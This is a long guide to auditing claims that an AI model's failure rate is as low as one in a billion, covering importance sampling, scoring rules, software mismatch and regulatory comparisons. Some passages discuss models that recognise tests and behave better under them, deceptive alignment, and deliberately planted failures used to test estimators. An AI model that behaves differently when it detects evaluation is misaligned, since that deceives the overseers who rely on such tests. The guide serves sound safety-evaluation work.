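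The two importance sampling methods performed best, and Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every token. The researchers developed and finalised the methods on four kinds of input before trying the other four, where the results were similar. An auditor should expect any evaluator to separate development inputs from test inputs in the same way, because the evaluator could otherwise adjust the settings until the estimates matched the references.

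Even 4.3 billion runs are too few to measure the smallest reference probabilities precisely. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about 4.3 times on average in that many runs, which gives the reference a relative standard error of 48%. The error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and about 5% at 10⁻⁷. If an estimate differs from one of the smallest references by a factor of two, the error may be in the reference, but a factor of 100 is clearly the estimator's error.

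### Ways to score the errors

An evaluator who tests an estimator on hundreds of events needs to combine the errors into a score, and the choice of score can determine which method looks best.

An underestimate can't have a relative squared error above 1, so a program that always prints zero scores 1. Direct sampling with N runs scores about 1/(Nμ) on average, which is 78 million for 128 runs and a probability μ of 10⁻¹⁰. By this measure, the useless program is 78 million times better than direct sampling, and its advantage grows as the event becomes rarer.

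This is how the odd token "TheNitrome" came to combine the worst estimates in its comparison with the largest apparent improvement over direct sampling.

Yang and colleagues instead count orders of magnitude:

log error = |log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|

An estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both have a log error of 1. An estimate of zero has an infinite log error. The researchers repeat the estimate many times and report the 95th percentile of the log errors, which they call the quantile log error. A value of 1 means 95% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The other 5% could be wrong by any amount, so the auditor should ask to see them too.

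Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio R of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = R − ln R − 1

This penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates, and the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite. The researchers' methods often returned zero, so before scoring the estimates they replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. They fitted the correction for each token without using that token, but the fit still used the true probabilities of the other tokens. An evaluator with a real one-in-a-billion figure usually has no true probabilities to fit to. The auditor should therefore ask for test results from the raw estimates, or from a correction that the evaluator chose beforehand and also applied to the reported figure.

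In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero, called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability μ and an estimate x, it is

loss = ∫ (t − μ) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = μ to t = x

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate and adds up the distance between t and the truth. Dividing by (t + ε)^α gives more weight to the part of the integral where t is near zero, so a larger α penalizes underestimates more. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. With ε = 0, the loss is half the ordinary squared error at α = 0 and the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2.

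The small positive number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. As a rule of thumb, ε is 1% of the smallest true probability in the test, divided by the largest error factor of interest. To average over events, the evaluator multiplies each loss by μ^(α − 2 − γ). With γ = 0, an error by a given factor counts about equally at every level of rarity, and with γ = 1, it counts ten times as much for an event ten times rarer. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 and γ = 0 for comparing methods neutrally, and α from 3 to 6 with γ from 1 to 2 for audits of catastrophic risks.

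The table compares the scores for a single event. The Shifted-Power Bregman column uses α = 1.5, γ = 0, and an ε small enough to ignore in every row but the last.

| Estimate | Relative squared error | Log error | Itakura–Saito loss | Shifted-Power Bregman loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too low | 0.98 | 2 | 94 | 16 |
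| 100 times too high | 9,801 | 2 | 3.6 | 16 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Finite, but depends on ε |

The right score depends on the purpose. For a safety audit, relative squared error is the worst choice in the table because it hides errors that make a model look safer than it is.

### The best method changes with the score

Parulekar and Liu repeated the 2024 benchmark without correcting the estimates. The importance sampling methods, which had come first in 2024, now came last on average. For the rarest tokens, they often found no input that triggered the event and returned zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. It treats the two parts of each activity pattern as independent, when they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu also found a bug in its public code, and fixing it improved its results, so the change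 in ranking isn't entirely due to the change in scoring.

They added their own method, which applies splitting to the model's internal activity. It starts with 2,000 activity patterns, and the progress score is how close the target token is to being the model's top-ranked output. The randomly changed copies don't come from real inputs, so the program needs a formula for each pattern's probability. The researchers fitted a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. The method therefore estimates the event's probability under this distribution, and this can differ greatly from its probability under real inputs.

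The table shows average Shifted-Power Bregman losses, where lower is better:

| Model | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting scores better when the score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although the methods nearly tie in the two-layer result. It scores much worse when the score penalizes underestimates more, because some of its estimates were far too low. An evaluator who chooses the score after seeing the results can therefore make either method look better, so the auditor should check that the score was chosen beforehand.

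The ranking also depends on how rare the events are. With the two-layer model and α = 1.5, splitting had a loss of 18 for events with probabilities between about 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 108 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. For events above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, splitting had a loss of 89 and Quadratic Logit Decomposition had a loss of 15. A test on these more common events would therefore have ranked Quadratic Logit Decomposition above splitting, even though it did worse on the rarest ones.

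Splitting's worst errors came mainly from the fitted distribution. In a test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low when the researchers used their usual Student-t distribution, compared with 11 when they used a normal distribution, which has thinner tails. The standard checks on the random changes had looked fine even in runs with severe underestimates.

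Repeating the estimates didn't expose these errors either. The researchers ran the method five times on each of 264 targets. For a typical target, the runs differed by about 25% or less, but the error varied across targets by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input. Run-to-run variation accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in log error, so someone who checked only whether the repeats agreed would have missed nearly all of the error in this test.

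### References from next-token probabilities

Yang and colleagues found a much cheaper way to get precise references for their method, Iterative Unalignment. Most of their test events consist of one particular token appearing at least once in the output. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for the tested model to draw that token, because at every step the model computes the probability that it will come next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives a value for each run:

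value = Σ P(the token comes next, given the text so far)

where the sum covers every step at which the token has not yet appeared. The token can make its first appearance at only one position, so the average of these values over all possible runs is exactly the probability that it appears at all. If the token has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten steps, every run contributes about 10⁻⁹, even though almost no run contains the token. One run also provides a value for every other token in the vocabulary.

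With 1,024,000 runs, the rarest event for Google's open model Gemma-2 had a reference probability of 1.08 × 10⁻⁹, with a relative standard error of 1.3%. Counting occurrences directly would take about 5 trillion runs to reach the same precision.

These reference values could be too low if the sampled runs miss a rare phrase that leads to the target token. Suppose the model writes some odd phrase with probability 10⁻⁷ and almost always follows it with the target token. A million ordinary runs have about a 90% chance of never containing that phrase, so the reference could come out at 10⁻⁹, with a small standard error, when the true probability is at least about 10⁻⁷. Close agreement with importance sampling makes this error less likely, because training the proposal to write the token may also make it produce such phrases more often, but both methods could miss the same phrase.

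### The results for Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues tested their method on 319 combinations of model, output length and event. GPT-2 Small continued the words "Once upon a time" for 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 wrote the first ten tokens of a story. The events were single tokens (246 cases), profanity scores above a cutoff (63) and combinations of three tokens (10). The 80 rarest events, all single tokens, had probabilities below 10⁻⁷, and 40 of them were below 10⁻⁸. The rarest profanity event had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the rarest combination about 10⁻⁶.

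For each single-token event, the researchers trained one proposal on 38,400 outputs, then drew 64,000 outputs from it and treated each batch of 128 as a separate estimate. Across the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the quantile log error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude. This means that for a typical event, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

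That is impressive for 128 draws, but a factor of 15 either side of 10⁻⁹ runs from about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The factor is also an average over events, so the error on the worst ones could be much larger. Every estimate for an event came from the same trained proposal, so the spread doesn't measure how much the answer would change if the evaluator trained a new one. An auditor should ask for several complete repetitions, including the training.

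The savings were large. For GPT-2 events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the researchers compared the cost of getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten:

| Output length | Draws with Iterative Unalignment | Draws with direct sampling | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 949 times |

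For the 50-token outputs, the method took about 37 minutes on one processor, compared with 25 days for direct sampling. Over all 80 events below 10⁻⁷, the median reduction was 5,670-fold. Gemma-2 needed 1,445 draws for ten-token outputs, about four times as many as GPT-2. The researchers suggest Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be one reason.

Combinations of tokens were harder still. The rarest one required "the", "was" and "connect" to appear in that order, with other tokens allowed between them, and had a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. The method needed 1,152 draws, 2,090 times fewer than direct sampling, but the reduction fell to 35 times when training was counted. When the same three words could appear in any order, the method needed 4,096 draws, even though the higher probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ should have made the event easier to estimate. The reduction was 196 times before counting training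 and 11 times after. The proposal now had to cover several orders, and it covered them less evenly.

### What success on tokens implies for deception or data deletion

The good results show that an altered language model can work as a proposal for events near 10⁻⁹, and that the importance weights can stay manageable for outputs of up to 50 tokens. They provide much less evidence about whether the method would work for failures such as an agent deleting data or deceiving its user.

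One difference is the training signal. To make a token more common, Yang and colleagues trained the proposal to give that token a higher probability at every step. This signal favors every way the event can happen, because they all contain the token. Nobody has an equally good signal for deception, which can be a false statement, a misleading omission or an altered log.

In a small experiment, the researchers tested the effect of a mismatched training signal. They used a proposal trained to write "connect" to estimate the probability of broader events, which also counted other tokens, and narrower events, which required other tokens as well. The error was lowest when the event matched the training and rose as the event became broader or narrower. The broader events are like the destruction of a database, which an agent can cause without using a delete command.

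A program can also determine with certainty whether a token is present, so the single-token tests have no judge errors. Data deletion is easier to judge than deception, since a program can compare the database before and after a run, but it would still have to distinguish deletions the user asked for from other deletions. Agent runs also contain thousands of tokens or more, which gives the weights far more chances to vary.

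ARC acknowledged a similar gap in the 2024 benchmark. A developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. The behaviors of real concern are more likely to involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world, such as forming and carrying out a plan. One motivation for the benchmark was deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is being trained or used, and behaves well only in training. The estimation methods would have to find that behavior among a very wide range of inputs, which is much harder than finding inputs that lead to a given token.

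Failing a token test is therefore more informative than passing it. If an estimator is inaccurate on short outputs, even with a perfect judge and a nearly ideal training signal, an auditor has little reason to trust its estimate for data deletion. If it passes, the auditor still needs tests that are closer to the reported failure.

### Design closer test events

Yang and colleagues regard finding events that are realistic, rare and easy to verify as a research topic in its own right. An evaluator can still combine several imperfect kinds of test, each of which resembles the claim in a different way:

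| Test event | Where the reference comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One token appears | Next-token probabilities | Long outputs, judge errors and an imperfect training signal |
| The same failure on riskier prompts | Counting direct runs | Extreme rarity |
| A known opening, followed by the failure | The opening's probability times the failure rate after it | The need to discover how the failure starts |
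| A planted failure | The same calculation, in a specially trained copy | Evidence that natural failures are equally easy to find |

Using riskier prompts is the simplest way to test the real judge and definition of failure. If some prompts cause data deletion in one run in 10,000, a million direct runs give a reference estimate with a relative standard error of 10%. The evaluator can then repeat the test at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ to see whether the errors grow. If the errors do grow, they may be much worse at 10⁻⁹.

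An opening phrase of known probability makes it possible to test the estimator on much rarer events. Suppose that the tested model begins its answer with a certain five-token phrase with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹, and that 500 of 1,000 continuations sampled after that phrase end in failure. The event "the answer begins with this phrase and then fails" then has an estimated probability of 10⁻⁹, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Only 1,000 runs are needed to create this one-in-a-billion test case, which uses realistic text and the real judge. Using several openings makes the test harder, because the proposal has to cover them all.

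Someone else can test whether the evaluator can discover an unknown way of failing by planting one. They take a copy of the tested model, choose an unusual opening and train the copy to fail after it. Training changes other probabilities too, so they have to measure both the opening's probability and the failure rate after it in the trained copy. If these are 10⁻⁷ and one half, the planted failure has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The evaluator then receives the copy and the general definition of failure, but not the opening. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ would mean the procedure missed the planted failure. A much higher estimate could still be right, since the copy may also fail in other ways.

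For data deletion, the planter could give an agent a dummy database in a test environment and add two routes to deletion, one through a delete command and another through an empty backup. For deception, the planted failure should ideally be one that a program can verify, such as an agent reporting that its tests passed when the log shows that they failed. Planted failures may be unusually easy to find if the training that plants them leaves strong traces in the model, or unusually hard if nothing before the trigger indicates them. Several people should therefore plant failures in different ways.

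The evaluator should run the same procedure on the test events as on the reported failure, including the training budget, number of draws, judge and stopping rule. Someone else should choose the events at random from a list and keep the reference probabilities hidden until the estimates are final. The evaluator can tune the settings on more common events first. Parulekar and Liu, for example, tuned their method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which direct sampling can measure.

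The test needs many events. If the procedure comes within a factor of ten on all of 20 test events, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for similar events is still 14%. With 60 successes out of 60, the bound is 5%. These bounds apply only to events like those tested, so 60 tests on single tokens can't replace even a few tests on realistic failures.

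## Add the errors that no sampling statistic includes

A bug in the code, a wrong decoding setting or an unrealistic prompt affects every repetition of an analysis in the same way, so the standard error doesn't include it. When the reported probability is 10⁻⁹, even a small chance of such a mistake usually matters more than that number.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That number is right only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the failure and A for "the analysis is sound". The probability that matters for a decision is

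P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X | A).

Suppose an evaluator reports 10⁻⁹ per response. Suppose also that the analysis has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, and that the failure probability is 10⁻⁴ if it does. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The possible flaw adds a hundred times the reported figure.

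This result averages two very different situations. A service with 2.5 billion responses a day would have a 99.9% chance of averaging 2.5 failures a day and a 0.1% chance of averaging 250,000.

A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also examine a particle collider safety report that put the risk of destroying the Earth through one mechanism below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

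That report did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been left to observe its destruction. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed the error. A corrected analysis then put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so an argument for safety can be flawed even when its conclusion is true. This is why the chance of a flaw is multiplied by P(X | not A).

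### The objection that the second number is a guess

Nobody can measure P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that it is very hard to estimate. They reply that even crude values are enough to change how we read a very small probability. The table shows how much a possible flaw adds to the reported figure:

| Chance of a flaw | Failure probability if flawed: 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
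| 1% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |

In seven of the nine cases, the addition is at least ten times the reported 10⁻⁹.

Leaving the term out is also a guess, because it assumes the term is zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk assessment, makes the related point that people who have to decide anyway can't avoid using rough and disputed probabilities.

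The auditor can also turn the guess into a requirement. For the addition to stay at or below 10⁻⁹, the two numbers must satisfy

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 10⁻⁹

If the analysis has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the one-in-a-billion figure can hold only if the failure probability is no more than one in a million even when the analysis is flawed. The evaluator needs separate evidence for that one-in-a-million limit.

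By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n direct runs without a failure should give the next run a failure probability of about 1/n. Ten thousand such runs give the 10⁻⁴ in the example, and a million would reduce the addition to 10⁻⁹. Direct runs don't help if they share the flaw, as they would if the judge misses a whole kind of failure.

A flaw could also have made the estimate too high, but correcting an estimate of 10⁻⁹ can lower it by at most 10⁻⁹ and can raise it by almost 1.

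A second, independent analysis helps a great deal. If each analysis has a 0.1% chance of a flaw, both are flawed in only one in a million cases, and the addition falls to 10⁻¹⁰. But two analyses that use the same prompts, judge and software are not independent.

Ord and colleagues apply the argument to their own paper too. An auditor who thinks there is only a 10% chance that this adjustment is right should still raise the 10⁻⁹ in the example to about 10⁻⁸. Ord and colleagues accept that people can calculate some small probabilities correctly, since running a lottery requires it. But a lottery has far simpler rules than a language model, and far fewer places where an error could go unnoticed.

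### Software that disagrees about token probabilities

One source of error in the importance weights is that the program that generates text and the program that trains the model compute different probabilities for the same tokens. Both load the same parameters, but computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly.

If every token's probability is off by 1% in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token output is wrong by a factor of about 150, because errors of 0.01 in log probability add up to 5. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel. The typical total is then 0.01 × √500, or 0.22, which changes the weight by about 25%.

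These errors probably share a direction, because a program is more likely to draw a rare token when rounding has raised that token's probability. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, derive this effect and conclude that the program that generated the text will tend to overestimate the probability of the rare tokens it drew. An evaluator who rescores the proposal's outputs with other software will therefore tend to get values of q that are too low and weights that are too high.

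Recent measurements come from reinforcement learning research, which uses the same kinds of software. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested two small Qwen3 models in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. When the generating program used 8-bit numbers to save memory and time, the mismatch was about 0.02 per token. On long responses it added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,300. With 16-bit numbers it was below 0.001 per token, which would change a weight by a factor of at most 1.6 over 500 tokens.

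The average error can be small even when a few tokens have large errors. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports log-probability differences of nearly 1.0 for some tokens, which is a factor of nearly 2.7 in probability. In one example, the training and inference programs assigned the highest probability to different tokens, so they would have written different texts at temperature 0.

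The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that these changes greatly increase the number of extreme errors. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports one bad case in which the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for 10% of tokens.

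Scoring the tested model and the proposal with the same program may cancel part of the error, because the two models are similar. The cancellation is least reliable for the tokens that matter most. Li, Xu and colleagues show that if rounding changes each of the model's raw scores by at most a small amount ε, the error in a token's log probability is at most about

2ε(1 − p)

where p is the token's probability. In the three-token example, each failing token has a probability of 0.001 under the tested model and 0.794 under the proposal. The limit on the error is almost five times higher for the tested model, so the proposal's error may be too small to offset it.

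Engineers can remove the mismatch. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes changes that made two programs produce identical probabilities for every token. A simpler step is to replace BF16, the usual 16-bit format, with FP16, which rounds eight times more finely. Qi, Liu and colleagues found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) that this switch made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

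Agreement in the evaluator's laboratory doesn't guarantee that users get the same probabilities, so the p in each weight should come from the software that serves users, run in the same number format. Even that software may not give fixed probabilities. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the server groups different users' requests into batches, and batch size can change the output for the same prompt.

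The auditor can measure the mismatch by scoring a few hundred failing outputs with both programs and summing the signed differences within each output. If a typical total is 5, a 10% error bar is meaningless.

### Decoding settings that hide failures

Top-p sampling, a common way to exclude unlikely tokens, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%, and drops the rest. In the three-token example, one harmless token has a probability of 99.9% at each step, so top-p sampling at 95% would drop every failing token. The failure probability would be zero in a test that uses top-p, but 10⁻⁹ in a service that runs the same model without it.

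An evaluator may have a good technical reason to change the sampling settings. Qi and colleagues tested a model's mathematical ability at the recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 95%, but switched to temperature 1 without top-p to compare the two programs' probabilities. If an evaluator makes the same switch to simplify the weights, the result is not a measurement of a service that uses the recommended settings.

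Top-p can also make the weights wrong when the evaluator uses it for the proposal. It drops the unlikely tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Li, Zhou and Lan warn that the probabilities the software reports may not be the ones it used for the draw. If the kept tokens hold an average of 99% of the probability at each step and the log contains the unscaled values, the weight of a 500-token output is about 150 times too high. The proposal also can't produce any failure that contains a dropped token, which makes the estimate too low. These errors can partly cancel, so the total may still look plausible.

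Saving only the text can cause another error, because software may split it into different tokens when reading it back and then calculate the probability of a different token sequence. Saving the token IDs avoids this.

### Differences between the test and real use

A figure also stops applying when the conditions it was measured under change. An agent that can't reach the company's backups can't destroy a database by restoring an empty backup over it, but a new tool might give it that access. A new system prompt or model version can also invalidate the figure.

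A few successful attacks can outnumber the failures that a one-in-a-billion rate predicts. If a service averages 2.5 failures a day, one person who finds a reliable way past the safeguards and uses it three times a day would more than double the total.

A harder problem arises if the tested model recognises a test and behaves differently. Suppose an agent deletes data with probability 10⁻⁹ when the prompt looks like a test and 10⁻⁵ when it looks real. Importance sampling estimates the probability for the prompts the evaluator used, so even a perfect estimate from test-like prompts would be 10⁻⁹. Direct sampling with those prompts has the same problem.

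*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an August 2026 study, found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. This doesn't prove that the models act on the difference. According to the same paper, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

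There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In an experiment on covert rule-breaking described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models' explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce the rule-breaking, and removing that reasoning could increase it. Recognizing a test can also raise the measured failure rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences.

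Other results suggest that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had limited effect on what they did. These results are reassuring for common behaviors, but 1% is ten million times 10⁻⁹, so a study that looks for gaps of that size can't rule out a smaller gap that is still far larger than the reported probability. Prompts and tool responses copied from real use would make the test harder for a model to recognize.

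### A precise answer to the wrong question

A January 2026 finance experiment shows how good an estimate can look when it is based on the wrong distribution. Aditri (2026), in *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification*, used importance sampling to estimate value at risk, the daily loss that an investment should exceed on only a small share of days. The estimator assumed normally distributed returns, but the simulated returns came from Student-t distributions with the same variance and more extreme losses.

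Under the most extreme distribution, the true loss exceeded on 0.5% of days was 3.39%, but the estimates averaged 2.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. More samples would have reduced the spread around 2.83% without moving the average closer to 3.39%.

The weight diagnostics couldn't detect the error because the weights compare the proposal with the assumed distribution, so the true distribution doesn't affect them. For all three Student-t distributions, the effective sample size was 91 and the largest weight made up 8.1% of the total, although the error nearly doubled between the mildest distribution and the most extreme.

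An error of about a sixth in the estimated loss corresponds to a much larger error in a very small probability. A loss of six standard deviations has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the normal distribution, but about 3 × 10⁻⁴ under Aditri's most extreme Student-t distribution, which is roughly 300,000 times higher.

A language model has an advantage here, because the evaluator can compute its output probabilities instead of assuming a bell curve. The same mistake can still come from an assumed distribution of prompts, or from the settings and software used to produce the probabilities.

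### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation's long-standing target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour can make such a number seem routine. The target began as a division of an accident budget. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s. If aircraft systems caused 10% of them, that was four per ten million hours, and the industry set a goal of less than one. Dividing that goal among an assumed 100 dangerous failure conditions gives

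10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each

Nobody derived the target from a test that had measured 10⁻⁹.

Manufacturers don't meet it by calculation alone, either. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told designers in its circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and that the aircraft must still be able to fly and land safely.

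The replacement, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps the no-single-failure requirement and describes its guidance as a supplement to engineering and operational judgment. The FAA drops the probability requirement for emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that no one can determine the probability of each scenario. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The prompts people might send to a chatbot are at least as hard to list as evacuation scenarios.

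Redundancy makes very small failure probabilities easier to support. If an accident requires three independent parts to fail on the same flight, and each fails once in a thousand flights, the probability of an accident is 10⁻⁹ per flight. Engineers can test each part thousands of times, but they also have to show that no common cause can disable all three. A single language model has no such separate parts, and several copies of it would tend to fail on the same inputs.

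### What nuclear regulators accept

According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the lowest failure probability that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴ per demand. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as an emergency shutdown. Without a robust justification, the lowest probability that can be claimed is about 0.3.

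To go below 0.3, the operator needs evidence of excellent development work and thorough checks by a team independent of the supplier. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but as one part of the case. When several different systems protect one of the most important safety functions and one of them uses a computer, at least one of the others should work without one.

A chatbot response and a demand on a reactor's safety system are different units, so their failure probabilities aren't directly comparable. If an auditor treated each response as a demand, 10⁻⁹ would be 100,000 times lower than the ONR limit. That limit reflects the difficulty of assessing complex software. Large language models are much harder to inspect than reactor safety software, but much easier to run millions of times. ONR also accepts that better techniques could one day justify a lower figure.

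ONR also tells inspectors to be wary when an operator combines several weak safeguards into one strong claim. Inspectors should credit low-integrity computer systems in the same accident sequence with a combined failure probability no lower than about 0.1, because shared software faults are difficult to rule out. An AI developer makes a similar claim when it multiplies a model's failure probability of 10⁻⁵ by a safety filter's miss rate of 10⁻⁴ to get 10⁻⁹. If the filter misses 1% of the model's actual failures, the combined probability is 10⁻⁷.

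## Decide whether to accept the figure: evidence to demand and a worked audit

The checks can give conflicting results. A figure may have a high effective sample size and close agreement between repeats, yet conflict with a failure that a red-teamer found in an afternoon. An auditor or developer who decides how to weigh such results after seeing them can justify almost any answer. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could choose the margin or the definition of loss that favors approval. It recommends declaring the specification and the decision rule before anyone reads the results.

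The procedure below is a proposal for such a rule. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, and several of its thresholds are judgment calls.

### What the developer should hand over

1. The full claim in one sentence, written before the final run. It names the tested model, decoding settings, inputs, unit, failure event and judge. An audit compares evidence with a claim, a scope and a set of criteria, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) explains. A developer who leaves one of these open can settle it later in their own favor.
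2. Every output drawn for the final estimate, with its token IDs, the judge's score and each token's probability under both the tested model and the proposal. The auditor can recompute the estimate and all the weight diagnostics from this file. It is small: 10,000 outputs of 500 tokens need about 60 megabytes. If the judge couldn't classify some outputs, the auditor should compute the estimate twice, counting them all as failures and then all as harmless.
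3. An account of how the evaluator built the proposal and chose it over the alternatives, including the training signal, the examples of failure and every setting tried. These details suggest which failures the proposal is likely to miss. A developer has good reason not to release an unsafe version of its model, so the auditor may have to examine the proposal on the developer's computers.
4. Fresh draws for the final estimate, taken after the evaluator has stopped changing the proposal. Yang and colleagues work this way. Suppose instead that an evaluator tries five equally good proposals and keeps the one with the smallest error bar, along with its draws. If each sample has a 37% chance of missing a large weight that supplies half the estimate, there is a 90% chance that the evaluator keeps a sample that missed it. Fresh draws bring that back to 37%.
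5. All repeats, including abandoned ones, with the reason for abandoning each. An apparent outlier may be the only evidence of a neglected kind of failure.
6. Results on events of known probability, some of them about as rare as the reported failure. These results measure the estimator's error directly.
7. The number of direct runs of the tested model, and their results. If the auditor rejects the estimate, these runs provide the bound that replaces it.

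### What the auditor can check at each level of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of model access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect all of the model's internals and train it further.

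| Access | Checks the auditor can run |
|---|---|
| Text only | Direct runs, rewordings of the prompt, a second judge on saved outputs |
| Token probabilities for the tested model | The above, plus a lower bound from the probabilities of known failures |
| Token probabilities for both models | The above, plus the importance weights, every weight diagnostic, and the weights of known failures |
| Weights of the tested model and the proposal | All of the above, plus new proposals, planted failures and a comparison of software |

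Token probabilities help only if the interface can score text the auditor supplies. A failing token may have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so an interface that lists only the few most likely tokens will usually leave it out.

An auditor with text access can redo the arithmetic in the developer's log but can't easily confirm the logged probabilities. If the interface lets them supply the beginning of an answer, they can draw the next token many times and count how often the logged token appears. Checking a probability of 0.3 to within about 5% takes 1,000 draws. The same precision for a probability of 0.001 takes over 400,000, and a single output may contain several such tokens.

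Outside auditors often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three billion direct runs in a week would require about 5,000 runs a second, while a million would require fewer than two. A text-only audit of that length is therefore much more likely to support a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ than one of 10⁻⁹.

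Developers have security reasons to limit access. For example, evaluators can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture. One compromise is "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model without copying its parameters (*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, 2025). This would suit an auditor who needs to inspect an unsafe proposal.

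The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access to match the code's different standards. For a one-in-a-billion claim, recomputing the weights would require at least their middle level, and building a second proposal would require the highest.

### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence required | What the auditor can report |
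|---|---|---|
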